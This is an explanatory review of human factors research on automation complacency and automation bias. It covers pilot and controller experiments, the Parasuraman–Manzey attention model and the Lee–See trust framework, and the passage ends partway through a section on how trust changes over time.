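# Integrated Models of Automation Complacency and Automation Bias

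## Complacency, automation bias and the explanations offered for them

Automation complacency and automation bias are two kinds of error people make when working with machines that usually function well. Automation is technology that selects data, transforms information, makes decisions or controls a process in place of a person. Complacency is monitoring this technology less than a stated standard requires, so that the person may miss its failures. Automation bias is using a computer aid's output instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. Both terms come from human factors, the field that studies how people work with equipment. Several theories now try to explain the two together.

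Complacency entered the research literature from aviation safety. Prinzel (2002), in *The Relationship of Self-Efficacy and Complacency in Pilot-Automation Interaction*, quotes two early definitions. The 1976 coding manual of a NASA system for reporting flight incidents defined complacency as self-satisfaction that may lead to a lack of vigilance, based on an unjustified assumption that all is well. In 1981 the aviation psychologist Earl Wiener wrote of "a psychological state characterized by a low index of suspicion". Both definitions describe a state of mind, which investigators can only infer, so experimenters have mostly measured how often a person supervising an automated process detects its failures. Researchers still dispute how much monitoring is enough, and some critics call complacency a folk concept that explains little.

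An accident at Detroit in August 1987 is a standard example. A Northwest Airlines crew tried to take off without extending the flaps and slats, the movable surfaces that give a wing enough lift at low speed. The crew had not used the taxi checklist, and the system that should have warned them was not working. The crash killed 154 of the 155 people aboard. Prinzel attributes the accident partly to the crew's complacent reliance on the aircraft's automation.

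The concept of automation bias comes from research on decision aids, which alert a person to an event or recommend a diagnosis or action but leave the decision to the person. In the 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier distinguished two errors that such aids make possible. An omission error is a failure to act because the automation gave no alert, as when a driver reverses into a low post because the parking sensor did not beep. A commission error is following wrong automated advice, as when a driver follows the navigation system the wrong way into a one-way street despite a clearly visible no-entry sign. The Detroit take-off fits the definitions of both an omission error and complacency, so the concepts of complacency and automation bias overlapped even though they developed in research on different kinds of work.

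### Missed failures in a simulated cockpit

An early laboratory study of complacency found little evidence of it. In 1989 Thackray and Touchstone had people control simulated air traffic with an aid that gave advice on possible collisions and failed twice in two hours. Participants reacted slowly to the first failure but faster to the second. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh suspected that the session had been too short and the job too simple. Participants had only one task, whereas pilots' incident reports tended to mention complacency when a crew had many things to do at once.

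Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, therefore built a busier test. Across two experiments, 40 people flew a simulation on a personal computer for four sessions of 30 minutes. In the multitask version, they did three tasks at once. They used a joystick to keep a target centred, switched pumps on and off to hold two fuel tanks at a set level, and watched four gauges for faults. The automation did most of the gauge monitoring.

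An earlier report from the same laboratory, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), details the procedure used with 24 adults. Sixteen faults occurred in every ten-minute block. When the automation detected one, a red light came on and the program corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation missed one, the green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice that a pointer had shifted and press the right key. The experimenters told participants to focus on the joystick and the fuel, because the gauges were under automatic control. They also said that the automation was imperfect and that participants had to catch whatever it missed.

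The experimenters varied the pattern of the automation's reliability. For some participants it stayed constant, at either 14 of 16 faults detected (87.5%) or 9 of 16 (56.25%). For others it alternated between those two levels every ten minutes. In the 1993 results, participants with constant-reliability automation detected 33% of its failures, while those with variable-reliability automation detected 82%. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When the experimenters removed the joystick and fuel tasks, leaving only the gauges to watch, participants detected nearly all the failures under both patterns.

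The 1992 report rules out several mundane explanations. The two groups had detected faults equally well when they did all three tasks by hand, and neither group traded accuracy for speed. The rarity of failures did not account for the misses either, since people who had seven failures to catch in each block did no better than people who had two. When the experimenters switched the automation off for the last 20 minutes, the constant-reliability group improved but still did not reach the level of the other group.

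Parasuraman and colleagues had predicted the effect of constant reliability from the psychologist Ellen Langer's idea of premature cognitive commitment. A person forms an impression of a device on first meeting it, sees it behave the same way again, and stops reconsidering the impression. If the automation keeps changing, the impression does not settle. The idea fits the data, though the experimenters did not measure anyone's impressions directly. The reliability levels tested were also far below those of a real cockpit, so the researchers were extrapolating when they expected complacency to be a problem at 99% reliability and above.

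### Wrong advice with the right answer on screen

Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick published the founding laboratory study of automation bias in 1999 as *Does automation bias decision-making?* Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the fullest account of the procedure. Eighty students each flew eight short simulated flights. They tracked a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when their aircraft passed a marked point on a map, and pressed other buttons when gauges entered a red zone. Half of them also had an automated monitoring aid, which announced these events and told them how to respond. The experimenters warned this half that the aid could miss events or give faulty directions, but assured them that the gauges and the map, which were on the screen throughout, were always accurate.

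Out of 100 events, the aid gave no alert for six and a wrong direction for another six. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directions (about 65%), and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. The omission figure is the stronger evidence because the unaided students faced the same events. They had no aid to give them wrong directions, so the commission figure has no such baseline.

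Aviation Today's *safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000) presented the results to the industry as grounds for alarm about cockpit design. Over all 100 events, however, the aided students averaged 88.67 correct responses, against 83.68 for the unaided. Compared with the unaided students, they lost about six correct responses on the twelve events where the aid failed and gained about eleven on the other 88. An aid can cause new errors and still be worth having, so any judgement that people rely on it "too much" has to consider both the losses and the gains.

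Professionals have made errors similar to those of students in a part-task simulation. Aviation Today also describes simulated flights in which virtually all the pilots shut down an engine after a false fire message, although they said on a later questionnaire that such a message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. The problem persists with current AI. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment on analysing tissue samples, medical experts gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice in 38 of 560 AI-supported assessments, about 7%.

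### Attention, trust, effort and responsibility

The 1993 experiment points most directly to attention, which people have in limited supply. A joystick needs constant correction, whereas a gauge under automatic control usually needs nothing, so a busy person moves attention to the joystick and misses faults on the gauge. That would explain why the misses almost vanished when the gauges were the only task. It would also explain omission errors with a decision aid, since someone who counts on an alert has less reason to scan the instruments. However, if the constant-reliability group had moved attention from the gauges to the joystick and the fuel, it might have scored better on those two tasks than the variable-reliability group, and Parasuraman and colleagues found no significant difference. Skitka likewise found that the aid did not improve tracking. These null results do not refute the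 account, because the 1992 groups were small and a little extra attention may not improve a joystick score, but they mean that the shift of attention is only inferred from the missed faults. The gauges' location on the screen was not the cause, because people with constant-reliability automation still missed failures when Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman moved the gauges to the centre of the display in a 1997 study.

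Trust is the attitude that an agent will help achieve one's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. It differs from reliance, which is the behaviour of using automation or acting on its output. In work that Prinzel reviews, Bonnie Muir proposed that people first base their trust in a machine on how predictably it behaves. Trust then falls after a malfunction and recovers if no more follow, so a long run without failures could leave a person trusting the machine and hardly checking it. This fits the finding that people missed more faults when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that automation that caught barely more than half the faults made people as complacent as automation that caught seven in eight, unless trust depends far more on consistency than on accuracy. Another difficulty is that Skitka's students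 followed most of the aid's wrong directions even though they underestimated its reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%. Their errors therefore did not come from overestimating how often the aid was right.

Differences between individuals are somewhat better evidence for the trust explanation. In Skitka's table of correlations, students who estimated that the aid gave more wrong directions made fewer errors of both kinds, as a trust account predicts. The accompanying text links higher perceived reliability to fewer errors, which is the opposite relation. The first reading fits the table's labels better, but the contradiction makes the result weak evidence.

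A person may also follow an aid simply to save mental effort. Accepting its message takes less effort than checking a gauge, comparing the two and deciding between them, and it usually gives the right answer. Aviation Today quotes Skitka and colleagues as saying that "most people will take the road of least cognitive effort". The attention account attributes neglect to the demands of another task, whereas a wish to save effort should operate even when there is nothing else to do. The near-perfect detection in the gauges-only condition therefore counts against effort-saving as the whole explanation, at least for sessions of half an hour. Skitka's aided and unaided students said they had tried equally hard, but their reports do not resolve this because the questions were about improving their tracking and responding faster, not about how much effort they put into checking the aid.

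The remaining proposal is that people respond to the aid as they do to a colleague, and so may leave part of the watching to it. Social psychologists use the term social loafing for the tendency to work less hard in a group than alone, and diffusion of responsibility for the weaker sense of duty that comes with sharing a task. Skitka cites an experiment by Harkins and Szymanski in which three-person groups made more than twice as many errors as lone individuals in detecting brief flashes on a screen. The students who agreed more strongly that the aid let them "off-load responsibility" made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors. However, they answered after the session and may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves. A follow-up with 144 students compared people working alone with two-person crews and found no difference in either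 kind of error. Loafing alone would predict more errors in the crews. Having a second person watching may have offset the loafing, but the experiment could not separate the two influences.

### Why researchers looked for a combined explanation

These mechanisms are compatible, and each leaves some result unexplained. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the word "over-reliance" on similar grounds. They argue that diverse mechanisms can produce errors with computer support, and that the usual remedies, more training or new procedures, do not address all of them. In Skitka's follow-up, for example, teaching students about omission and commission errors reduced the commission errors but left the omission errors as frequent as before, which would be odd if both had exactly the same cause.

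An integrated model is a theory that explains complacency and automation bias through one set of causes and their effects on each other. For instance, trust might determine how much attention a person gives to the instruments, while other tasks limit the attention available. The main reason to expect such a theory to work is that the two founding experiments were so similar. In the 1993 experiment, participants missed a shifted pointer while the green light stayed on. In Skitka's experiment, students missed a gauge in the red zone because the aid gave no alert. Two research traditions gave different names, complacency and automation bias, to almost the same mistake on almost the same equipment.

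Parasuraman and Manzey's *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) turned that resemblance into a model. They reviewed both literatures, found each effect in novices and experts, and concluded that the two were "different manifestations of overlapping automation-induced phenomena", with attention in the central role. John Lee and Katrina See had earlier built a framework around trust. Omission errors are easy for either approach to explain, because in both research settings the person fails to notice something. Commission errors are harder to explain, because the person follows explicit advice that the instruments contradict. The person may have failed to look at the instruments, or may have looked and still believed the computer.

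## The Parasuraman–Manzey model, which puts attention at the centre

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey trace most complacency and automation bias to the same failure of attention. In their 2010 model, a person who has come to expect good performance from a machine pays less attention to the raw information behind its output. If the machine then fails to alert the person to an event, the person misses it, and if the machine gives wrong advice, the person follows it. The errors differ because the machine failed in different ways, but in both cases the person neglected information that would have exposed the failure.

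This was already a familiar explanation of omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* extended it to commission errors, which researchers had usually treated as a decision bias, meaning that people gave the computer's advice too much weight against other evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had already raised this possibility in 1999, when they wrote that people might make commission errors either because they did not look for other information or because they discounted it. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, point out that only discounting is a bias in the decision itself. Someone who accepts a diagnosis without checking the readings behind it behaves like a complacent operator who has stopped watching an automated process. This resemblance allows one model to cover both lines of research.

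The model is a diagram of boxes and arrows with a written explanation. Parasuraman and Manzey offer it as a "heuristic framework" for research and design. Because it has no equations, researchers can use it to predict which conditions make errors more likely, but not by how much.

### From complacency potential to error

The causal chain starts with characteristics of the person and of the automated system. The personal characteristics are fairly lasting ones, such as personality and attitudes to technology. The system characteristics are how much of the work the automation does, how reliable it is and how consistent that reliability is. Together, these determine the person's complacency potential, which is a tendency to be less attentive with that particular system.

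Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman introduced the term "complacency potential" in 1993 with a questionnaire about people's attitudes to automation in general. In 2010, Parasuraman and Manzey tied it to one system at a time, so a pilot might have a high complacency potential with an autopilot that has never malfunctioned and a low one with a weather display that has. Complacency potential in their sense can also rise or fall over a single session, while a general attitude to automation may stay the same for years.

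A person with a high complacency potential may still monitor well. Whether the tendency affects behaviour depends on two other factors in the model, the task context and the operator's state. The task context is mainly the other tasks that compete for attention and the workload they create. The operator's state covers temporary conditions such as fatigue and motivation. When these factors are unfavourable, complacency potential leads to what Parasuraman and Manzey call an attentional bias in information processing. The operator may not look at the relevant information, or may look at it without processing it well enough to notice what it shows.

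The next box in the diagram is a loss of situation awareness. Situation awareness is the human factors term for an up-to-date grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. An operator who has stopped reading the instruments knows only what the automation shows. The diagram then branches on whether the automation is working. If it is, the gap in the operator's knowledge has no consequence, but if it has failed, the operator makes an omission or commission error.

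Separating the tendency, the neglect and the error helps to explain some of the early results. In the model, participants in the 1993 experiment could have had the same attitude to the machine with or without other tasks, but only the busy ones had a reason to act on it. If complacency were just that attitude, participants should have shown it even when the gauges were their only task. The model also explains why Thackray and Touchstone found no complacency in their single-task study.

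The separation also means that a missed failure by itself is poor evidence of complacency. Someone who monitors diligently can still miss a fault, and someone can neglect the instruments for months without making an error because the automation never fails in that time. To find out whether someone is complacent in the model's sense, an experimenter has to observe where the person's attention goes, which the founding experiments did not do.

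The evidence for some of the arrows is uneven, including the evidence on level of automation. Researchers describe this level partly by the stage of work that the automation supports. In a 2000 taxonomy by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, the stages are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. An alarm that names a specific fault does more for the operator than a general warning light, and one that also recommends a response does even more. If more automation raises complacency potential, people should make more errors when an aid that recommends responses is wrong.

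Two experiments that Manzey and colleagues review found this pattern. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) gave pilots one of two aids for handling in-flight icing. One aid reported whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and the other also recommended what to do. Pilots made more correct decisions with either aid when it was accurate. When it was inaccurate, they did worse than with no aid, and the loss was larger with the aid that recommended an action. Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) found a similar result for military command decisions, where wrong advice did the most harm when the aid recommended one specific option as the best.

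However, these results do not isolate the effect of attention. A pilot told only that the ice is on the tail still has to work out a response and may discover the contradiction while doing so, whereas a pilot given a recommendation can skip that reasoning. This difference could explain the larger loss even if both pilots looked at the same instruments for the same time.

Lorenz and colleagues (2002) found the reverse pattern in a simulated process control task. Their most highly automated aid carried out a repair by itself unless the operator vetoed it, and its users spent more time cross-checking its diagnoses than people who had to carry out the repair themselves. However, the veto had a fixed time limit, so the groups worked under different time pressure, and strong practice effects further complicated the comparison. When Manzey and colleagues compared three aids, complacency and automation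 bias appeared regardless of how much the aid did. The level of automation may still matter in some settings, but these experiments do not show that more automation generally makes people more complacent.

### How experience changes complacency potential

The outcome of each encounter with the automation feeds back into complacency potential through two loops. In one, uneventful use raises it. An operator skips a check, the automation turns out to be right, and the operator has saved some effort without any harm. After many such episodes, the check seems pointless. Parasuraman and Manzey liken this process to "learned carelessness", a term from social psychology for people becoming less cautious when risky behaviour repeatedly has no bad consequences. The loop reinforces itself because a more complacent operator skips more checks and so sees more evidence that skipping them is harmless.

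In the other loop, experiencing a failure lowers complacency potential. An operator who suffers the consequences of an error, or catches the automation in a mistake, watches it more closely afterwards. Thackray and Touchstone's participants reacted faster to the second failure, which is consistent with this loop.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that simple practice does not overcome complacency, even in experts, and the loops offer a reason. Practice with automation that seldom fails is mostly uneventful, so a pilot with thousands of hours on a dependable system has had more opportunity to learn carelessness than a beginner has. Those hours make the pilot better at operating the system but give no reason to check it.

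Parasuraman and Manzey also conclude that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is hard to reconcile with the failure loop if training includes practice in which the aid goes wrong, because the model implies that experiencing a failure should reduce complacency potential. A verbal warning provides no such experience, and Skitka's students followed most of the wrong directions despite receiving one. The conclusion is therefore easier to accept for verbal warnings than for practice with an aid that fails.

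In the model's feedback loops, a failure lowers complacency potential only if the person finds out about it. Someone who misses a shifted pointer behind a green "OK" light may never learn that anything went wrong, and would then count the episode as another success for the automation. Complacency would therefore hide some of the evidence that could correct it. In workplaces where the results of an error appear late or reach a different person, the correcting loop would be weak even if the automation failed fairly often.

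The failure loop alone would not have predicted the results of the early experiments from Parasuraman's laboratory. When reliability was constant, people who had seven failures to catch in each block did no better than people who had two, even though they would have noticed roughly three times as many failures. People did better when reliability varied. It seems that people can come to expect a steady rate of failure, so that each new failure does little to make them more watchful. The model can accommodate these results because consistency is one of its system properties.

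### One operator, from correct diagnoses to a wrong one

We can follow a single operator through the diagram using the simulation in which Manzey and colleagues tested these ideas. The operator supervises the life-support system of a space capsule, which has five automatic subsystems for oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity. When something breaks, a master alarm comes on and the aid displays a diagnosis. The operator selects the matching repair from a menu. The repair takes 60 seconds, during which the operator has to control the affected subsystem by hand. The operator must also record the carbon dioxide level every minute.

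The readings that could confirm or contradict the diagnosis are hidden until the operator clicks on a tank, a flow meter or a history graph, which then stays open for ten seconds. Each fault has its own symptoms, and for most faults two to four readings are enough to check the diagnosis. The experimenter can therefore record exactly which information the operator called up before accepting the aid's advice.

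Suppose the operator is new to the task and fairly positive about technology. At the first alarm, the aid displays a diagnosis of a blocked oxygen valve. The operator opens all the relevant readings, sees that they match the diagnosis, and orders the repair. The warning signal turns green. The next few diagnoses are also correct. The operator's attitudes and the aid's properties set the initial complacency potential, and every correct diagnosis raises it a little.

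Some alarms later, the operator opens one reading instead of three. The carbon dioxide entry is due, the oxygen level is drifting, and each extra click delays the repair. Under the load of the other tasks, the operator's tendency to check less has become an attentional bias. With nothing else to do, the same operator might still have checked everything. Situation awareness has already declined, because the operator's knowledge of the capsule now comes mostly from the aid. But the aid's diagnosis is right again, the signal turns green, and complacency potential rises further.

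Then the aid diagnoses a leaking valve when the real fault is a defective sensor. If the operator orders the valve repair without opening the readings, the missing check causes a commission error. The operator might also open the right reading while thinking about the overdue carbon dioxide entry, fail to take in what it shows, and order the same wrong repair. A recording of mouse clicks would still show a complete check. If neither the aid nor the master alarm had signalled a real fault, the same inattention could have caused an omission error.

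After the wrong repair in this simulation, the warning light stays red and the operator has to keep controlling the subsystem by hand until a correct repair is under way. The operator's complacency potential then falls, and they open more readings at the next alarm. The loops may differ in strength. In Manzey and colleagues' second experiment, failures had stronger effects than good experience.

### What eye movements show

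Eye-tracking can supply some of the direct evidence about attention that the founding experiments lacked. Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, studied experienced, fully qualified air traffic controllers in a simulation of "Free Flight", a proposed system in which pilots and controllers would share responsibility for decisions. In the first experiment, a reliable automated aid for detecting conflicts between aircraft improved the controllers' performance and reduced their mental workload. In the second, the aid was imperfect, and the controllers detected a particular conflict better without it.

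The gaze recordings link that result to attention. The controllers who missed the conflict had looked at the radar display less when they had the aid than when they worked manually. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's explanation, which requires that they looked less at the raw information from which they could have found the conflict themselves. The finding is more persuasive than another result from students on a laboratory task because the participants were professionals doing something close to their own job. However, the performance comparison concerned only one conflict, and looking less may accompany a miss without having caused it.

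Metzger and Parasuraman's findings also make a simple workload explanation less likely. A reliable aid lowered the controllers' mental workload, which should have left them more attention for the radar. If workload were the only cause of neglect, lowering it would also make the aid's failures easier to catch. Yet the controllers who missed the conflict evidently did not use the aid's help to watch the radar more. Complacency potential can explain this, because it affects what people do with the attention that automation frees.

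Attention also involves more than gaze. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman had already found that people still missed failures when the gauges were at the centre of the screen. Duley and colleagues (1997) laid the automated display over a task that participants had to watch constantly, so they could not neglect the automated task by looking at a different part of the screen. The complacency effect remained. Parasuraman and Manzey's concept of attentional bias therefore covers both failing to look at information and processing it poorly when it is in front of the person's eyes.

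Duley and colleagues' result suggests, but does not prove, that people looked straight at the failures and did not see them. Sharp vision covers only a small area around the point of gaze, and a pointer on top of a tracking display can still be a little way from the target that the person is following. The experiment does rule out the idea that separation on the screen explains complacency, so designers cannot count on removing the problem by moving displays closer together.

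Li and Li make a similar distinction in *Vigilant Air Traffic Control*, a study of missed warnings. They divide controllers' failures to detect visual warnings into "ordinary blindness", "look but fail to see" errors and misinterpretation, and attribute each to a disruption at a different stage of detection. To tell these failures apart, they applied machine learning to eye movements from a simulated control task. Because they studied overlooked warnings rather than automation failures, their work does not test the 2010 model. However, they treat looking without seeing as something an experimenter might identify from a person's eye movements, whereas Duley and colleagues had to infer it from the fact that people still missed failures.

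A larger gaze study supports one part of the model and casts doubt on another. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored three automated displays that were correct 70%, 85% and 95% of the time. Participants detected fewer automation failures when their workload was high, which fits the model's task context box. But they divided their gaze about equally among the displays, and reliability hardly affected how well they detected failures. If higher reliability raises complacency potential for a particular system, people should have looked least at the display that was correct 95% of the time.

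Parasuraman and Manzey could reply that complacency potential depends on experience, and that participants may not have had time to learn which display was reliable. They could also reply that participants may have formed a single impression of all the automation. Both replies are plausible, but the result agrees with the 1992 and 1993 findings on constant reliability. Across these experiments, the level of reliability mattered less than the diagram suggests.

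Participants in the 2019 study also failed to detect the automation's misses about two and a half times as often as its false alarms. An attentional account can explain the difference, because a false alarm draws the person's eyes to the display and a miss does not. Skitka's students, however, had more trouble with the aid's wrong directions than with its missing alerts. The two studies used different tasks and counted different things, so the results do not contradict each other. But they suggest that how often people make each kind of error depends on more than attention to the instruments. It may also depend on whether the aid only raises an alarm or tells the person which button to press.

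### Errors outside the model

Parasuraman and Manzey exclude from their model automation bias that does not come from selective or inattentive processing. The main example is discounting, in which a person opens the right reading, understands that it contradicts the aid, and decides to believe the aid anyway. This person's attention has not failed, so making the reading more conspicuous would not help.

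The medical experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* who gave up a correct judgement for wrong AI advice seem to belong here, because they had already taken in enough of the tissue sample to judge it correctly. Sarter and Schroeder's pilots are harder to classify. They could feel the cues that contradicted the faulty aid through the aircraft's movement, so looking elsewhere would not have shut those cues out. The pilots may have been too busy to register the cues, in which case the model applies, or they may equally have registered them but trusted the aid more. They would have made the same choice in either case, so we can't tell from the error rate which explanation is correct.

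Manzey and colleagues later listed three possible sources of commission errors: incomplete cross-checking, inattentive processing of contradictory information, and active discounting of that information. The 2010 model covers the first two, so how much of automation bias it explains depends on how common discounting is.

Parasuraman and Manzey also leave out users who lack the knowledge to check the automation. A patient given a computer's reading of an X-ray might study the image with complete attention and still be unable to tell whether the reading is right. The patient may rely on the computer too much or too little, but not because of inattention. The model excludes such users because every step depends on the person being able to discover the failure by attending properly to available information. It therefore applies only to trained operators and other users who can interpret the raw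 data, the kind of people most of the underlying experiments studied.

These restrictions make the claim of integration more modest than the word suggests. Parasuraman and Manzey wrote that automation bias "also" depends on attentional processes like those behind complacency, so the decision biases described in older accounts may still contribute.

### Trust in the model

Parasuraman and Manzey give trust a prominent role in their written explanation, where overtrust induces the attentional effects. Their final diagram, however, has no box for trust. It shows a path from the properties of the system to inattention, with no attitude in between.

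Complacency potential has roughly the role in the model that one would expect trust to have. It rises when a system is reliable and consistent and during uneventful use, and it drops after a failure. Muir had described trust in machines in almost the same way. A reader could conclude that complacency potential is the same thing as trust, and that a person's general attitudes to technology set its starting level. On that reading, Parasuraman and Manzey's model is a theory of trust in which trust affects performance through attention.

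The definitions do not quite allow complacency potential to be equated with trust. Trust is an attitude, whereas complacency potential is a tendency to behave in a certain way, and a person can have the tendency without the attitude. A nurse who has silenced hundreds of harmless alarms may stop checking them out of habit, despite having a low opinion of the equipment. Skitka's students are a real example. They underestimated their aid and still followed most of its wrong directions, although their low estimate should have made them cautious if complacency potential just meant trust. Their behaviour is less surprising if complacency potential includes habit and the pull of other tasks, but then overtrust is only one possible cause of inattention.

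Manzey and colleagues treated trust and automation bias as separate in their research. They planned their second experiment to follow how the two develop together as people gain experience with an aid, and they expected feedback from that experience to drive both. This approach is reasonable, but it leaves open whether trust causes the inattention or whether both respond to the same run of successes and failures. The diagram does not settle this, because it has no arrow that starts or ends at trust.

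## The Lee–See framework, in which trust guides reliance

Six years before Parasuraman and Manzey published their diagram, Lee and See, in *Trust in automation*, drew one with trust at its centre. They wanted to explain why people sometimes rely on automation too much and sometimes too little, errors that researchers call misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. Inattention could explain the crew's error but not that of the mill operators, who knew about the controllers and did not want them. Lee and See's framework covers both errors because a person can trust a machine more or less than it deserves.

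### Why trust is an attitude

Before 2004, researchers had defined trust as an expectation, as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone else's actions, and as the state of being vulnerable. Lee and See defined it as an attitude, drawing on the social psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, who argued that beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a pilot might believe that an autopilot has held its altitude on every previous flight, feel comfortable letting it fly the plane (trust), plan to engage it after take-off, and then engage it (reliance).

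Separating trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behaviour, lets researchers ask how much of the reliance trust explains. If they defined trust as the use of automation, they would misread many ordinary situations. They would infer distrust when an operator had no time to switch on a controller, and trust when an operator left it on because three other jobs needed doing.

Skitka's students underestimated how often their aid was right, yet they followed most of its wrong directions. In Lee and See's terms, the students' estimates measured a belief, whereas trust is partly a feeling about what one believes. Two people can agree that an aid is right nine times in ten and still differ in how comfortable they are relying on it. The result therefore does not rule out trust as a cause of the students' errors, although their trust would have had to be much higher than their own estimates warranted.

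Lee and See expect trust to matter most when a system is too complex or a situation too uncertain for people to evaluate all their options. People have little need to trust a system when they can check each of its outputs in a second.

### What people base their trust on

People can base their trust on three kinds of information about automation. Performance is what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it has been. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the person is using it for that job. For a lorry driver using a navigation app, the app's record of getting the driver to places on time is performance information, its use of live traffic reports is process information, and the fact that its designers made it for cars is purpose information. That last fact could sensibly reduce the driver's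 trust in a route with low bridges, even if the app has never been wrong.

People also use one kind of information to infer another. They infer from a long run of good results that the method is sound, and from a clear statement of purpose what results to expect. According to Lee and See, trust with several bases tends to be stable, while trust with only one can collapse easily. Most of their support for this comes from research on trust between people, so applying it to machines is partly extrapolation.

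Muir had expected trust in machines to develop as it does in close relationships, first from predictability, then from dependability and finally from faith. When Muir and Moray tested this in 1996 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, they found the opposite order. Lee and See attribute this to people relying on whatever information they have. A new operator who has read a description of the automation knows its purpose before seeing it perform, so faith can come first. In *Revisiting human-machine trust* (2021), Lee, Yamani and colleagues repeated the experiment with undergraduates and found that faith was not the best predictor of overall trust. Together, the two results count against a fixed sequence, as Lee and See would expect, but Lee and See's explanation could fit almost any order.

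### How information becomes trust

Lee and See describe three processes that turn information into trust. In the analytic process, a person reasons from evidence, for example by estimating how often an alarm has been false. This takes effort, and people seldom calculate so carefully. In the analogical process, a person judges the automation by its category, its reputation or a rule. In an experiment they cite, false alarms slowed people's responses to warnings. Gossip that understated the rate of false alarms counteracted this effect, even though the participants' own experience had not changed.

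In the affective process, people feel uneasy when a machine violates their expectations and comfortable when it confirms them, often without working out why. Lee and See give this process the most weight because they think feelings influence reasoning more than reasoning influences feelings. Part of their evidence comes from a gambling task. Healthy players showed a change in skin conductance, a sign of emotion, before making risky choices, and they began to avoid these choices before they could identify them as risky. Patients with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex could still reason but played much worse.

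A gambling task is very different from control-room work, and the evidence from automation is less clear. In one study that Lee and See review, people trusted and relied more on a system that pointed out possible targets when its images were more realistic. They may have responded emotionally to the vivid images, but they may also have inferred that a system with better images was a better system.

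However, the affective process suggests how trust could produce the inattention in Parasuraman and Manzey's model. Lee and See argue that emotions help people decide where to direct their limited attention. An operator who feels uneasy about a pump has a reason to look at it, but a busy operator who feels comfortable about it will probably look at something else.

### How well trust matches the machine

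Lee and See recommend making people's trust in automation appropriate rather than increasing it. They describe the match between trust and the machine in three ways.

Calibration is how closely a person's trust matches what the automation can do. Trust above the automation's capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes levels of capability. Trust has poor resolution if, for example, a person trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time almost as much as one that is right 95% of the time.

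Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of the automation or a particular moment. Suppose an aid is right 98% of the time in clear weather and 60% in heavy rain, and each condition occurs half the time. Someone who always treats the aid as 79% reliable has perfectly calibrated trust on average, but trusts it too little in clear weather and too much in rain. Lee and See would say this trust lacks temporal specificity, and an experimenter who asked about trust only once, at the end, would not notice.

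Functional specificity means distinguishing between the parts of a system. In the pasteurisation experiments, a fault in one automatic controller did not reduce people's trust in similar controllers that worked independently. Participants in the 2019 gaze study may have lacked this specificity, since they looked about equally at displays of different reliability. Noticing that a particular pump has failed is probably easier than learning from scattered errors that one display is somewhat less reliable than another.

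Based on these distinctions, Lee and See suggest that designers show operators how the automation has performed in different conditions, reveal its intermediate results and keep its methods simple enough to understand. They also suggest that less capable automation may sometimes be the better choice, if people can judge more accurately when to rely on it.

### From information to reliance and back again

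The framework is a closed loop. For example, an operator who runs a pump in a pasteurisation plant can set it to automatic or manual control. The operator reads the flow rate on a display, hears from a colleague that the automatic controller is good, and uses this information to form a belief about what the controller can do. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI* (2025) treats forming this belief as a separate process, because a person who misjudges a system at this point will base their trust on false expectations. The belief then influences the operator's trust, which influences their intention to use automatic control.

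Trust is only one influence on that intention, along with workload, perceived risk, self-confidence and the effort of setting up the automation. For example, an operator may take over by hand when a mistake would ruin a whole batch, even if they trust the controller, or leave it on despite doubting it because the heater needs attention. People also sometimes switch to a different mode just to find out how it behaves.

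An operator who intends to use the controller may still run out of time to engage it, or may configure it wrongly. Once the pump is running, its performance depends partly on conditions outside the operator's control, such as poor maintenance. The display shows the results, giving the operator new information with which to begin the loop again.

Self-confidence is the best supported of these other influences. Lee and Moray found that people tended to choose manual control when they had high self-confidence and little trust in the automation, and automatic control in the reverse case. In a study of a vehicle navigation aid, errors reduced drivers' trust and reliance more in a familiar city, where their own knowledge was a good alternative to the aid, than in an unfamiliar one. People can also misjudge how their own ability compares with the automation's. In another experiment that Lee and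 See cite, people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that performed exactly as well as they did.

Much like Parasuraman and Manzey's model, the framework includes workload and can therefore explain why people missed failures mainly when they had other tasks. The disadvantage is that researchers who observe only the missed failures cannot tell whether trust, workload or both caused them.

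### How quickly trust changes

The framework's account of trust over time comes from Lee and Moray's 1992 experiment. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) describes the procedure. Participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant with two pumps and a heater, each of which they could control automatically or by hand. They completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust from 1 to 10 after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately. Trust rose slowly while the pumps worked and fell sharply after each fault.

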